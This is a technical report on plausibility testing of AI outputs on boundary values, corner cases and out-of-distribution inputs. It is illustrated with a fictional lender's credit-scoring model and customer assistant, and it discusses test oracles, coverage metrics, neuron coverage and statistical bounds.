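# Plausibility testing of AI outputs on boundary values, corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs

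## What a plausibility test checks

A plausibility test checks whether an output is reasonable by stated criteria when the tester doesn't know the exact correct answer. The practice is much older than AI. Engineers estimate a load by hand before trusting a computed one, and German courts expect company directors to check the plausibility of the expert advice they rely on. Similarly, someone testing an AI system gives it an input and judges whether the output could be right. Such checks matter most on extreme, rare or unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary test sets contain few of these and developers learn little from the usual scores about how the system handles them.

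### The test oracle problem

Most software tests depend on someone knowing the correct output. *A Mapping Study On Testing Non-testable Systems* describes a routine in which the tester generates an input, works out the expected output, runs the system and compares the actual output with the expected one. Any discrepancy counts as a fault. A *test oracle* is whatever determines whether an output passes. It can be a known answer, a rule, a second model or a person. For a program that adds 19% sales tax to a price, a pocket calculator can serve as the oracle. A price of 200 euros must become 238 euros, and any other result is a fault.

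Often no such calculator exists. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the *test oracle problem* as the challenge of telling a system's correct behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Where nobody has automated the oracle, a person has to judge the output, and Barr, Harman and colleagues regard this as the bottleneck that holds back automated testing in general. Davis and Weyuker were already writing about "non-testable" systems in 1981.

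With machine learning, testers normally have no expected result to check an output against, which used to be a special case. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the course outline of an international board that certifies software testers, explains that developers write out the steps of a conventional program, whereas a machine-learning system extracts patterns from data and applies them to new inputs. A tester can work out the expected result from written steps, but not from a few million learned parameters. ISO's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a guideline on testing AI-based systems, ranks this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, as the main challenge in the field.

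### An invented lender

This report uses a fictional consumer lender, with made-up figures, as its example throughout. The lender runs two AI systems. The first is a scoring model that takes five facts about a loan applicant and returns a probability of default, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay.

| Input to the scoring model | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 75 years |
| Yearly income | 0 to 500,000 euros |
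| Loan amount | 1,000 to 100,000 euros |
| Years in the current job | 0 to 50 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments) | 0 to 100% |

The second is an assistant that answers borrowers' questions in free text, for instance about what happens if they miss a payment.

Suppose a 44-year-old with an income of 38,000 euros, seven years in her job and a debt-to-income ratio of 25% applies to borrow 12,000 euros, and the model returns 6%. Nobody can look up the right figure. If the lender approves the loan, it will learn in a few years whether she repaid, but either outcome is compatible with 6%. If it turns her down, it will never learn whether she would have repaid. The assistant is difficult to test for a different reason. A borrower's question usually has many acceptable answers, and the tester cannot list them all in advance.

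Past loans help up to a point. The lender can label each old application as repaid or defaulted and compare the model's outputs with these labels, which developers call *ground truth*. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a newer specification on testing AI systems, defines ground truth as the value attached to an item of labelled data and adds that this value need not match the real world. For example, if a borrower stopped paying and her brother paid off the loan, the lender's files may well record it as "repaid".

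Labels are also scarce for unusual inputs. Suppose the lender keeps 20,000 past loans for testing, and only 12 went to applicants over 70 with a debt-to-income ratio above 90%. Getting all 12 wrong would lower the model's overall accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, too little to notice. The lender also couldn't tell from the 12 outcomes what the model should have returned. If each applicant had a 25% probability of default, independent of the others, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing between one and five defaults, a rate of 8% to 42%. The model's output could therefore be badly wrong and still be consistent with the observed rate.

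A tester can still recognise some outputs as wrong. DevelopSense, a blog on software testing, gives an example of this idea, which it credits to Weyuker. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72 has failed, whatever the right value is. Similarly, a default probability of 1.3 is wrong for any applicant. A model that returns 2% for one applicant and 30% for another who earns one euro more has probably made an error too, but here the tester is relying on a judgement about lending rather than on mathematics.

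### Plausible and correct

The cosine check would accept an output of 0.9 for the cosine of 72 degrees, although the correct value is about 0.31. An output can be plausible or correct without being both.

A question to the lender's assistant shows both cases. A borrower owes 10,000 euros at 1% interest a month and pays 143.47 euros a month, which clears the debt in 120 months. She asks how long it would take if she doubled her payment to 286.94 euros. The answer "60 months" sounds right but is wrong, while the correct answer, a little over 43 months, sounds odd. Her first ordinary payment covers 100 euros of interest and reduces the debt by only 43.47 euros. If she doubles that payment, the interest is still 100 euros, so the debt falls by 186.94 euros, more than four times as much.

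A reviewer relying on intuition would probably pass the first answer and fail the second, which is why the definition of a plausibility test requires *stated* criteria. Suppose the reviewer has written down beforehand that faster repayment at the same interest rate must lower the total a borrower pays. Sixty payments of 286.94 euros come to 17,216 euros, and so do 120 payments of 143.47 euros. The 60-month answer breaks the rule, so the reviewer can reject it without working out the right one. The rule doesn't catch every wrong answer, since it would accept 50 months as well as 43.

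Such a verdict can be wrong in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes with terms from decision theory. In a *miss*, a program passes although it did something wrong. In a *false alarm*, it fails although it behaved appropriately. An oracle helps the tester decide whether a program passed, but sometimes it leads her to the wrong decision. The essay dismisses as a myth the idea that an oracle simply tells her the answer.

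The tester has some control over whether she gets more false alarms or more misses. If a lender requires only that a default probability lie between 0 and 1, it will get no false alarms but will miss nearly every bad output. If it requires each new score to stay within one percentage point of last year's model, it will miss few changes but spend much of its time investigating improvements. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. For a lender, a false alarm takes up an analyst's afternoon, while a miss can lead to a loan to someone who cannot repay it.

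Plausibility also differs from accuracy, robustness and calibration, which developers measure more routinely. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match known answers, so measuring it requires labels that a plausibility test does not need. Robustness research aims to limit undesired changes in a model's outputs in real use, whether or not an attacker causes them, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies across many cases. If a credit-scoring model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the applicants it gives a 10% probability of default will default.

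A model can be robust, well calibrated and accurate and still return nonsense for particular people. Suppose 5% of a lender's borrowers default and the model returns 5% for everybody. The model is perfectly robust, because its output never changes when the input is disturbed. It is well calibrated, because 5% of the people it scores at 5% do default. If the lender treats a score of 5% as "will repay", the model is also right 95% of the time. Yet it gives the same score to an applicant with no debts and to one whose entire income already goes on debt payments. A single plausibility test comparing those two applicants would reveal the problem.

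### Boundary values, edge cases, corner cases and unfamiliar inputs

Testers use several overlapping terms for unusual inputs. A *boundary value* is an input at, just inside or just outside the limit of a permitted range, or of a class of inputs that the system should treat alike. For the lender's age field, the boundary values are 17, 18 and 19 at one end and 74, 75 and 76 at the other. Testing such values, known as boundary value analysis, is standard in conventional software, and ISO includes it in its 2025 specification for AI. It can catch mistakes that programmers typically make at limits, such as writing "over 18" where they meant "18 or over".

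The technique still matters for a learned model, even though the model contains no line of code about the age of 18. Ordinary code checks the form and prepares the numbers for the model, and that code has the usual weaknesses. For example, an income of 0 euros is permitted, but calculating the debt-to-income ratio then requires division by zero, so the number the model receives in that field depends on a convention a programmer chose. Training data is also often sparse near the ends of a range, which gives the model few examples to learn from there.

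An *edge case* is an input that is extreme or rare in one respect. For this lender, an example is an applicant who earns 480,000 euros a year but is otherwise ordinary (42 years old, nine years in the job, a modest loan). In a *corner case*, several values are extreme or rare together, even if each is permitted on its own. An example is a 19-year-old who earns 480,000 euros a year, started the job this month and already spends 95% of that income on debts. This applicant is within every range in the table. An 18-year-old with 50 years in the current job would be too, although that combination is impossible, and the scoring model would still return a probability.

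An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is of a kind that the training data did not contain or barely contained. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training data, not on the permitted range. If the lender advertises to school leavers, its files may be full of 18-year-olds, and the model has then learned a great deal about applicants aged 18, even though 18 is a boundary value. Suppose instead that the lender trained its model on salaried employees and starts lending to farmers, whose income arrives once a year after the harvest. A 45-year-old farmer with an income of 40,000 euros and a loan of 20,000 is out of distribution, even though none of these numbers is unusual. For the assistant, a question about a type of loan that the lender introduced after training would be a similar case.

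Many testers treat "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms, but in *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, whether something is a corner case depends on the model as well as the input. The article gives the example of a classifier that must tell apart two traffic signs, a speed limit of 30 and a ban on overtaking, using German and Scandinavian versions of the signs. Some of the samples look strange to people, but the article doesn't say which of them are corner cases for the model. It recommends that developers collect corner cases that cause incorrect behaviour and use them for training and validation.

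That usage makes sense for people trying to improve a classifier, since they have little interest in a strange picture it already handles well. But it is awkward for planning tests, because nobody could list the corner cases before running the model, and the list would change with every retraining. From here on, both words therefore describe only the input. An edge case has one extreme or rare value, and a corner case has several at once. The 19-year-old with the 480,000 euros is a corner case whether or not the model scores her sensibly.

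### Who asks for such tests

Several standards bodies and authorities want developers to test AI systems where the right answer is unclear or conditions are poor, though they seldom use the same terms. ISO's 2020 guideline, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, has a separate clause on the oracle problem. Its chapter on black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, covers several techniques relevant to the problem. Combinatorial testing tries combinations of input values, which is how a tester would find the 18-year-old with 50 years in the job. Back-to-back testing compares the system's output with that of a second system. Metamorphic testing checks how outputs relate when the inputs are related in a known way.

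ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a 2025 specification linked to the older guideline, takes a risk-based approach. Testers list what could go wrong, weigh how likely and how harmful each risk is, and choose their tests accordingly. ISO asks for tests of whether the model performs acceptably within the intended context of use, and considers it essential to repeat them periodically once the system is running. Testers have to interpret "acceptably" largely for themselves, and someone at the lender still has to decide what score is acceptable for a 75-year-old. ISTQB's syllabus for testers now also covers the difficulty of defining oracles and teaches metamorphic testing for situations where traditional oracles are insufficient.

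The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), provides practical criteria for testing AI systems, suggests methods and tools for technical and document-based tests, and describes a process for applying the catalogue. The BSI intends it to support the implementation of the EU's AI Act and wrote it in English because it is meant for banks and insurers across the EU, which would include the invented lender.

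Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI*, an advisory firm's summary of guidance from the German financial supervisor BaFin, uses the phrase "plausibility checks". It lists these checks, along with fixed thresholds and performance monitoring, as one possible way to oversee models that firms retrain regularly or that adapt to new data automatically. The guidance is not binding, as the legal news service Mondaq notes, so a lender could argue for other controls.

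The AI Act, by contrast, is law. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with certain exceptions. Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, while other articles cover what a provider must do after a failure. According to a paraphrase by the company Bauer Group, providers have to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and make the system resilient against errors, faults and inconsistencies in its operating environment. Article 15 does not prescribe plausibility tests by name, but they bear on its requirement of resilience to errors. For example, an applicant may type one zero too many into the income field, and no past loan record shows the correct output for the mistyped income. To show that its system copes with her application, the lender has to specify beforehand what a reasonable response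 would be and then check whether the system gives one.

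## Describing the expected inputs and measuring coverage

The lender has to decide which applications its model should handle before it can decide how the model should respond to an unusual one. A system's *expected-input domain* is the written description of the inputs and conditions it should handle. Transport engineers call this the *operational design domain* (ODD). Testers use it to tell a strange but legitimate input from one that the system should never have to answer. They also need it to measure *coverage*, the share of a defined set of input classes, combinations or scenarios that their tests have exercised.

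### Writing down the expected inputs

Two employees could read the lender's table of permitted ranges differently. "Yearly income" might mean income before or after tax, and the table doesn't include a rule for someone who started a job eight months ago. The description should therefore define each variable and give its unit and source. Suppose the lender chooses income before tax, as shown on recent payslips, and completed years in the job, so that eight months count as 0.

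The lender next removes impossible combinations of values from the model's domain. If nobody can start work before the age of 15, an applicant's years in the current job can't exceed their age minus 15, which rules out the 18-year-old with 50 years in the job. The 19-year-old who earns 480,000 euros stays in the domain because that combination is rare but possible. Typing errors can still produce impossible combinations, so the lender lists them as inputs that the application form must reject and tests the form, rather than the model, on them.

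The description also has to state the operating conditions, which are facts that aren't among the five inputs but affect how to interpret them. The farmer from the previous section passes every range check because no variable records how a person earns a living. A line such as "employees and pensioners living in Germany who apply for a consumer loan in euros" would put the farmer outside the domain. The lender could also include farmers, but they would remain out of distribution until it had trained the model on examples of them.

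A language system has no numerical ranges of this kind, so the lender describes the assistant's expected inputs with classes.

| Dimension | Classes for the lender's assistant |
|---|---|
| Topic | Payment dates, missed payments, early repayment, interest, personal details, complaints |
| Language | German, English, Turkish |
| Length | Up to 5 words, 6 to 40, 41 to 200, over 200 |
| User's intent | Learn a fact, get a calculation, get advice, change the contract, misuse the assistant |

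These classes are less clear-cut than age bands. "Can I skip July?" could be a question about the rules or a request to change the contract, and the right response depends on which the borrower meant. Two employees could separately label the same 200 real messages and compare their labels. If they often disagree about a class, the lender should clarify its definition before counting the tests in it. The lender should also list topics the assistant should decline, such as tax advice, since borrowers will ask about them.

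### Precedents from aircraft and cars

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to describe expected inputs at two levels. The *operational domain* covers the conditions under which the aircraft or the whole system operates, while the ODD applies to the machine-learning component inside it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes several objectives from EASA's concept paper on AI. Under one, the applicant should define the parameters of the component's ODD and, where applicable, trace them to the corresponding parameters of the operational domain. Under another, the applicant should provide evidence that the trained model is stable across the whole ODD.

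Tracing would have exposed the lender's problem with farmers. "Employees and pensioners" is a condition on the lending business, which corresponds to EASA's upper level, and none of the model's five inputs matches it. The model can't detect applicants outside those two groups, so the lender needs a separate check, such as a question about employment on the form.

The latest final version of the concept paper is Issue 2, from March 2024. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. The agency is also writing rules, and it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on these closed in March and that a second proposal, for individual areas of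 aviation, is still to come. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of the operational domain lie and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

Developers still have to work out much of the method themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies defining the two domains and keeping them traceable to each other as a key remaining challenge. DM-08, one of EASA's anticipated means of compliance, calls for test data that cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness. It does not specify how an applicant would demonstrate that completeness, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

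The corresponding document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers safety-related AI in series-production vehicles. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and already lists it for revision. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British Standards Institution, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera system that has to recognise stop signs.

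Hawkins divides the input space into a *semantic* part, which describes the environment in which the car must operate safely, and a *syntactic* part, which describes the data that reach the system, such as image size and resolution. For the lender's assistant, topics and intents would be semantic, while the maximum message length and the accepted file types would be syntactic. A component in front of the sign detector can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, so the detector only has to handle images of a certain quality. The lender's form filters inputs in the same way when it rejects the 18-year-old with 50 years in the job.

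The use case then lists features of the environment. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs have three. One requirement is to have data on "each viable combination" of these features. If all of them are viable, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The original dataset holds about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, but one image of every combination for every class would take 74,304. The developers in the use case found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. This gives better coverage of rain, but it doesn't show that the dataset includes heavy rain combined with, say, strong glare and a damaged sign.

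### Coverage by classes and by combinations

The simplest coverage figure is the share of classes that the tests include. Suppose the lender divides each of its five inputs into five bands. Five tests can cover all 25 bands, since each test contains one band of each input. The tester could put all the lowest bands into the first test, all the second-lowest into the next, and so on. She would then report 100% coverage without testing a young applicant with a high income.

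Counting pairs of bands reveals this gap. Five inputs form 10 pairs of inputs, and each of these has 5 × 5 pairs of bands, which gives 250. Some of them cannot occur. With work starting at 15 at the earliest, age limits the time in the job as follows:

| Age band | Longest possible time in the job | Job bands ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 9 years | 16–30 and 31–50 |
| 25–34 | 19 years | 31–50 |
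| 35–49 | 34 years | None |
| 50–64 | 49 years | None |
| 65–75 | 60 years (the form allows 50) | None |

The job bands 0–1, 2–5 and 6–15 are possible at any age. Three pairs are therefore impossible and 247 remain. If the lender's tests hit 210 of these, they cover 85%. The 37 missing pairs are more useful than the percentage because each specifies a new test, for example an applicant aged 65 to 75 who has just started a job. The tester also has to choose realistic values within each possible pair, since someone aged 24 with 12 years in the job falls into permitted bands but would have started work at 12.

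Covering pairs of bands is a compromise between covering single bands and covering every full combination, of which there are 5⁵ = 3,125, or 2,750 without the impossible ones. Each test contains ten pairs, so 25 well-chosen tests could cover all 250 pairs if none were impossible. With the exclusions, the lender may need a few more. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) provides the main empirical argument for testing only small combinations. It found that software failures in several fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions, but its evidence concerns conventional software. A learned model may combine all five inputs in every score, so a lender that covers every pair could still miss a failure that needs three unusual values together. The lender can also count triples where a mistake would be serious.

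*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus et al., 2021) uses the same count to compare two datasets, measuring the share of combinations in one that are absent from the other. Suppose this year's loan applications contain 240 of the possible pairs of values, and 12 of those never occur in the training data. The difference is 5%, and the lender knows which 12 pairs the model has to score without having seen an example. The direction of the comparison matters because pairs that occur only in the training data are not counted.

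The number of combinations grows quickly in larger systems. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center apply their method to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They divide the relative altitude into 100 bins, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. These four variables alone give about 6.1 million combinations before any reduction, about three times the 1.97 million rows in the database of earlier test runs.

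To make the task manageable, their method first merges variables that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation. It then removes combinations that are provably impossible or not critical. For example, if the aircraft will pass each other within seconds, a large difference in altitude can no longer turn into a conflict. Finally, it divides what remains into bins, with widths that depend on how critical each variable is. Stefani and colleagues report that the method reduces the space by about 60% and keeps every safety-relevant combination. Coverage is then

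covered combinations ÷ remaining combinations,

and they accept only a value of 1. Unlikely combinations stay in the count unless the certification authority agrees to drop them, which matches the lender's decision to keep the 19-year-old.

The same method is harder to apply to the assistant. Its four dimensions yield 360 full combinations and 119 pairs, but Stefani and colleagues restrict their approach to variables that have a natural order or can be sensibly mapped to one. Topics and intents meet neither condition, so the lender can't narrow a bin near the dangerous end. It would have to split "missed payments" into subtopics by judgement.

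A coverage figure depends heavily on choices such as the width of each band. With a single age band from 18 to 75, one test counts as covering every age. A covered combination may also contain an undetected fault. Stefani and colleagues cite an older model of software failure by Voas, in which a test must reach the fault, the fault must disturb the program's internal state, and that disturbance must show in the output. Covering a bin meets only the first condition. A plausibility test also requires someone to have written a rule that the bad output breaks.

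### Counting neurons

Programmers also measure how much of the code their tests run. For a neural network this measure is nearly useless, because every input runs the same lines of arithmetic. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A *neuron* is one of the small computing units in a network, and it counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a chosen threshold. If the tests do this for 640 of 1,000 neurons, *neuron coverage* is 64%.

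DeepXplore changes an input step by step until several networks that perform the same task disagree, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The other networks serve as the test oracle. In one case, a driving model correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Pei, Cao and colleagues found thousands of such errors, but because disagreement between networks exposed them, the result doesn't establish that a test suite with higher neuron coverage is better.

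Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined that assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage to existing methods for generating inputs that fool a network. The resulting test suites found fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and skewed the network's predictions towards particular classes. A tester who aims for higher neuron coverage may therefore end up with worse tests.

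More recent work has returned to measuring the inputs. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) compared neuron-based criteria with measures of how varied the test images are, using five networks and four datasets. One of the diversity measures was far better than the neuron-based criteria at indicating which test sets would reveal faults. Stefani and colleagues also ignore the inside of the network and count combinations of operating conditions. The lender has practical reasons to do the same, since its scoring model may be a set of decision trees, which has no neurons, and its assistant's supplier may not let customers see inside the model.

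### What 300 passes prove

The lender needs a random sample to estimate how often its model fails, because none of these coverage figures measures that. Suppose it runs the model on 300 randomly drawn applications and every output passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 3%, that chance is about one in 9,000, so the lender can rule out a rate that high. For a rate of 1%, it is just under 5%.

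The usual *zero-failure bound* is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is about 1% for *n* = 300. With 30 tests the bound is about 9.5%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. A quick approximation for larger samples is 3 divided by *n*.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the population the model will serve. Hand-picked tests break this assumption. Suppose the model returns absurd scores for everyone over 65, who make up 8% of applicants. A tester who picks 300 applicants aged 18 to 64 will see 300 passes and calculate an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 8%. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly have included someone over 65.

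If she deliberately picked difficult cases, she can conclude that the failure rate among ordinary applicants is lower only if the cases she finds difficult are also the difficult ones for the model. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, warn that among three or four inputs on which a learned function works, there may be another on which it doesn't. She also can't infer from 30 failures in 300 hand-picked cases that the failure rate for applicants in general is 10%.

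Even with a proper sample, the bound applies only to failures that the test can detect. If the test checks only that scores lie between 0 and 1, 300 passes are evidence that at most about 1% of applicants get a score outside that range, but not that the scores inside it are reasonable.

The lender's 20,000 past loans are a poor source for the sample because they include only approved applicants. A plausibility test does not require repayment records, so the lender can sample from all applications, including those it rejected.

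### Random samples or targeted tests

Researchers disagree about how much of the testing should rely on random samples. Nessler and colleagues, from Johannes Kepler University Linz, a software research centre and the inspection company TÜV Austria, consider them indispensable. They ask for a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. They concede that nobody can write down a mathematical distribution for a realistic application. Instead, the developer should describe in words how to gather one random sample at a time, clearly enough that informed outsiders would understand it the same way. For the lender, that could be "any completed application that arrives through the website or a branch during a calendar year, whatever the decision".

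They illustrate the danger with a knife whose makers developed it on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use, it squeezes crooked cucumbers instead of cutting them and has trouble with some unripe melons. On this view, a test set chosen to be "representative" proves little, and a fixed test set becomes less useful the more it is used. If the lender's developers try ten versions of the model on the same 20,000 loans and keep the best, those loans have influenced the choice of model and no longer provide an independent test.

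In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) keep the three requirements when describing TÜV Austria's audits. The common problems they encountered include leaks of test data and inadequate domain definitions. This practical experience is useful, but it comes from organisations that developed the audit method and offer it to customers.

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Hutchinson and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view, arguing that machine-learning developers focus on how likely an error is relative to a reference dataset, which discourages them from looking for corner cases with severe consequences. Software engineers, by contrast, have deliberately stress-tested systems for decades.

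Applicants over 70 with a debt-to-income ratio above 90% account for only 0.06% of the lender's past loans. If such people are equally rare among all applicants, a random sample of 300 has an 84% chance of containing none of them. The lender would need about 5,000 random applications to be 95% sure of including even one, whereas a tester can write 50 such applications by hand in an afternoon. The model could be wrong about every such applicant and still easily meet a 1% limit on its overall error rate.

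Nessler and colleagues accept that drawing more samples from critical regions can be efficient, provided the developer adapts the performance measures and can justify this mathematically. Suppose applicants over 65 with high debts make up 1% of applications. The lender draws 300 of their applications at random, and another 300 from everyone else. If the system fails on 30 applications from the first group and none from the second, the lender can estimate a failure rate of 10% for the first group, which adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Both estimates are valid, and the first shows a problem that the overall rate would have hidden.

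This works only if there is a group to sample from. There may never have been a 19-year-old applicant with an income of 480,000 euros, so the tester has to invent one, and the result is a judgment about that single input rather than a failure rate. In the stop-sign use case, Hawkins similarly adds images at the extremes of the expected ranges to the final test data, along with combinations that experts consider especially hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

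Since plausibility tests matter most on rare inputs, the lender should spend most of its effort on targeted tests, and it can use coverage to find which of them are missing. It needs the random sample mainly to support any percentage it reports to its supervisor. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) first checks whether a single dataset reflects the distribution of operating conditions, and only then whether it contains all relevant combinations. These two aims still conflict, because every case a developer adds to fill a gap makes the data a little less like the real distribution. The lender can avoid this by keeping the targeted tests and the random sample in separate files. If it adds the 37 missing pairs to its 300 random applications, it improves coverage but can no longer calculate the bound from the combined file.

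## Choosing boundary values and corner cases

The lender can start its file of targeted tests from the table of permitted ranges. In boundary value analysis, the tester takes five values for each input: the minimum, the value just above it, an ordinary value, the value just below the maximum, and the maximum. "Just above" and "just below" mean one step in the unit the form uses, such as one year or one euro. The ordinary value should be typical rather than the middle of the range, since the middle of the income range is 250,000 euros and few borrowers earn that much. The lender takes its ordinary values from the 44-year-old's application for 12,000 euros, which the model scored at 6%.

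| Input | Minimum | Just above | Ordinary | Just below | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 | 19 | 44 | 74 | 75 |
| Yearly income (euros) | 0 | 1 | 38,000 | 499,999 | 500,000 |
| Loan amount (euros) | 1,000 | 1,001 | 12,000 | 99,999 | 100,000 |
| Years in the current job | 0 | 1 | 7 | 49 | 50 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0% | 1% | 25% | 99% | 100% |

### One extreme value at a time

The smallest plan changes one input at a time and leaves the other four at their ordinary values. Testing four extreme values for each of the five inputs, plus the ordinary applicant, takes 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 tests. If a score looks wrong, the tester knows which value caused it.

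Four of the 21 tests describe people who can't exist. An 18-year-old and a 19-year-old with seven years in the job would have started work at 11 and 12, and no 44-year-old has spent 49 or 50 years in a job. The tester therefore gives the two young applicants 0 years in the job and makes the two long-serving ones 70 years old. Each of these tests now differs from the ordinary applicant in two values, so she also scores a 70-year-old with seven years in the job to separate the effect of age from the effect of long employment. For the test with an income of 0, she enters whatever debt-to-income ratio the lender's software substitutes.

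Values just outside each range, such as an age of 17 or a loan of 100,001 euros, bring the total to 6 × 5 + 1 = 31. These ten extra tests have an exact expected result, because the form should reject them all. Each should contain only one bad value. A 44-year-old with 51 years in the job breaks the rule about starting work at 15 as well as the limit of 50, so a rejection wouldn't show that the limit works. A 75-year-old with 51 years in the job breaks only the limit. According to the table, the form should reject a ratio of 101%, but some people do owe more in payments than they earn, so the lender may decide that the table is wrong.

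Researchers have disagreed about whether boundary values find more faults than random inputs do. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2022) cites an early study by Hamlet and Taylor in which random testing did better. It also cites a later study by Reid, who found boundary value analysis more effective on a real software project than either random testing or picking inputs from each class. Both studies predate today's learned models. The 31 tests take so little effort that the lender can run them anyway.

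### Several extreme values together

None of these tests contains a real corner case, because at most two values differ from the ordinary applicant's. Testing every combination of the five values per input would take 3,125 tests, the same number as for the five bands per input in the previous section. A computer can score that many applicants in moments, but someone has to decide whether the scores are reasonable.

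Pairwise selection needs far fewer tests because each test covers ten pairs. The original 21 tests cover only 90 of the 250 pairs of values and miss all 160 pairs that combine two extreme values.

The rule about starting work at 15 makes eight of the pairs impossible, which raises the minimum from 25 tests to at least 31. The tester needs ten applicants to pair both 49 and 50 years in the job with each of the five incomes, and all ten must be 74 or 75. She needs six more to pair those two ages with each of the three shorter periods in the job, and another 15 to pair the three younger ages with each of the five incomes.

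A pairwise set would include an 18-year-old asking for 100,000 euros and a person with no income asking for the same amount, but it may not include an 18-year-old with no income asking for that amount. Failures are also harder to trace, because most applicants in the set are extreme in several ways. The tester should therefore run the one-at-a-time tests first and fix any failures they reveal.

### Boundaries nobody wrote down

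A learned model can also change its behaviour abruptly at values that aren't listed in any table. If the lender's model consists of decision trees, training may have placed a split at an income of 29,950 euros without anyone choosing that number. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) notes that the borders between classes are often unknown in programs produced by machine learning.

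Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed a way to measure such jumps. They started from the derivative in calculus, which describes how fast a function's value changes as its input changes. Since many programs handle text or dates rather than plain numbers, they replaced subtraction with a general notion of distance. For a program *P* and two inputs *a* and *b*, they calculate

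*Q*(*a*, *b*) = distance between *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) ÷ distance between *a* and *b*.

The *program derivative* at *a* is this quotient for *a* and its nearest neighbour. A high value means that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output.

For example, the lender's model might return 6.0% for an applicant who earns 38,000 euros and 5.8% for an otherwise identical applicant who earns 39,000. The quotient is 0.2 percentage points divided by 1,000 euros, or 0.0002 points per euro. If the model returns 2% at 29,949 euros and 30% at 29,950, the quotient is 28 points per euro, which is 140,000 times as high.

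The tester has to choose how to measure distance, and her choice affects what she finds. One euro and one year are each the smallest step the form allows, but a year is a much bigger change for an applicant. If she counts both as a distance of 1, steps in age will displace steps in income at the top of her list. She could count 500 euros as one year, or rank the pairs separately for each input. For data with no obvious distance, Feldt and Dobslaw suggest using file compression to measure it. Two texts are similar if compressing them together takes hardly more space than compressing one alone.

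They tried the idea on a program that adds two numbers and must reject negative inputs and any input or sum of 6 or more. A map of the quotients showed a triangle within which the program returned a sum. The map for a faulty version had a larger triangle, because that version accepted sums of 7 and above.

Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, introduced the term *boundary value exploration* for the search for boundaries. Exploration suggests where boundaries might be. Analysis then clarifies where they are and where people expect them, and testing checks whether the two agree. They asked the date library of the programming language Julia for the latest possible date and received 31 December of a year with 15 digits, but the library also accepted the following day. When they raised the year by one and entered the 31st again,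 the library returned the 28th without an error message.

### Automated search for boundaries

AutoBVA, a tool that Dobslaw and colleagues presented in 2022, explores a program without its specification or source code. It picks a random starting input and looks for a boundary nearby. The simpler of its two search methods tries only the immediate neighbours. The other takes larger and larger steps in one direction until the output changes, then narrows the gap to two adjacent inputs. AutoBVA measures the distance between outputs by the difference in their length as text, which is crude but fast.

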